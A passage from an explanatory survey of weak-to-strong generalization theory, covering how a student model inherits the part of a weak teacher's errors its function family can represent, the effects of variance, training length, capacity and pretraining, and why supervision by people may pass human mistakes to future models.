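Some mistakes are much easier to copy than others. A student may never find a rule behind errors scattered at random, but it can easily learn to call every fox in snow a cat. Li and Cai, building on a 2024 result by Moses Charikar and colleagues, make this exact for a student that finds the best squared-error fit within a linear family of functions. The teacher's error splits into a part that the family can represent and a part that it cannot, and only the first part reaches the student:

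student's error = error with true labels + inherited part of the teacher's error.

Suppose the teacher's squared error of 5 is the sum of two parts, 4 and 1, and a student trained on true labels would have an error of 2. If the student's family can represent only the smaller part, the student's error is 2 + 1 = 3, lower than the teacher's. If it can represent only the larger part, the error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is higher. So two equally accurate teachers can produce students with very different errors.

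Later theoretical work mostly examines what lets a student avoid copying the teacher's errors. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) finds that, in one simple type of network, a suitable student can always improve on a teacher whose errors come mainly from variance, the part of the error that changes from one training sample to another. For related networks, Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, show that the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's, so that cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to a hundredth. They also identify conditions under which the student does not improve on the teacher.

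In many of these theories, the student has more capacity than the teacher, a stronger penalty on complexity or a shorter training time. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a linear student with none of these advantages. It has the teacher's capacity and trains to the end by the teacher's method, but sees the teacher's answers at only a limited number of inputs. Its parameters can change only in the directions those inputs span, so it cannot copy the teacher exactly. This limit can filter out the teacher's errors, but it can also remove correct parts of the teacher's rule, as it did when the earlier linear student could not recover the sloping line from a sample that lacked (1, 0).

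The timing that Burns and colleagues observed also has some theoretical support. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyse small image networks and find that, with plenty of data, the student corrects its teacher's labels early in training and can get worse later. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training too long, and adds that the weak teacher must itself generalize well and give reliable probabilities, so a strong student cannot compensate for every weak teacher.

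It is less clear how much weaker than the student the teacher can be. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports an image test in which the share of the gap recovered fell steadily as the teacher became weaker relative to the student. The chess results show the same pattern, but on language tasks larger students recovered more from the same teacher. Pretraining may explain some of this difference. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that a large language model needs pretraining to recover the truth from noisy labels, even though simpler models can do so from random starting weights.

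Pretraining also calls for caution about supervision by people. Burns and colleagues point out that their students had already been pretrained on a great deal of human writing, so the knowledge they needed may have been unusually easy to bring out. A future model may have to answer questions whose answers no human text contains. It may also have learned to represent human mistakes very well, whereas the students in these experiments had little reason to represent the mistakes of a small language model. By Li and Cai's formula, such a model would inherit those human mistakes.
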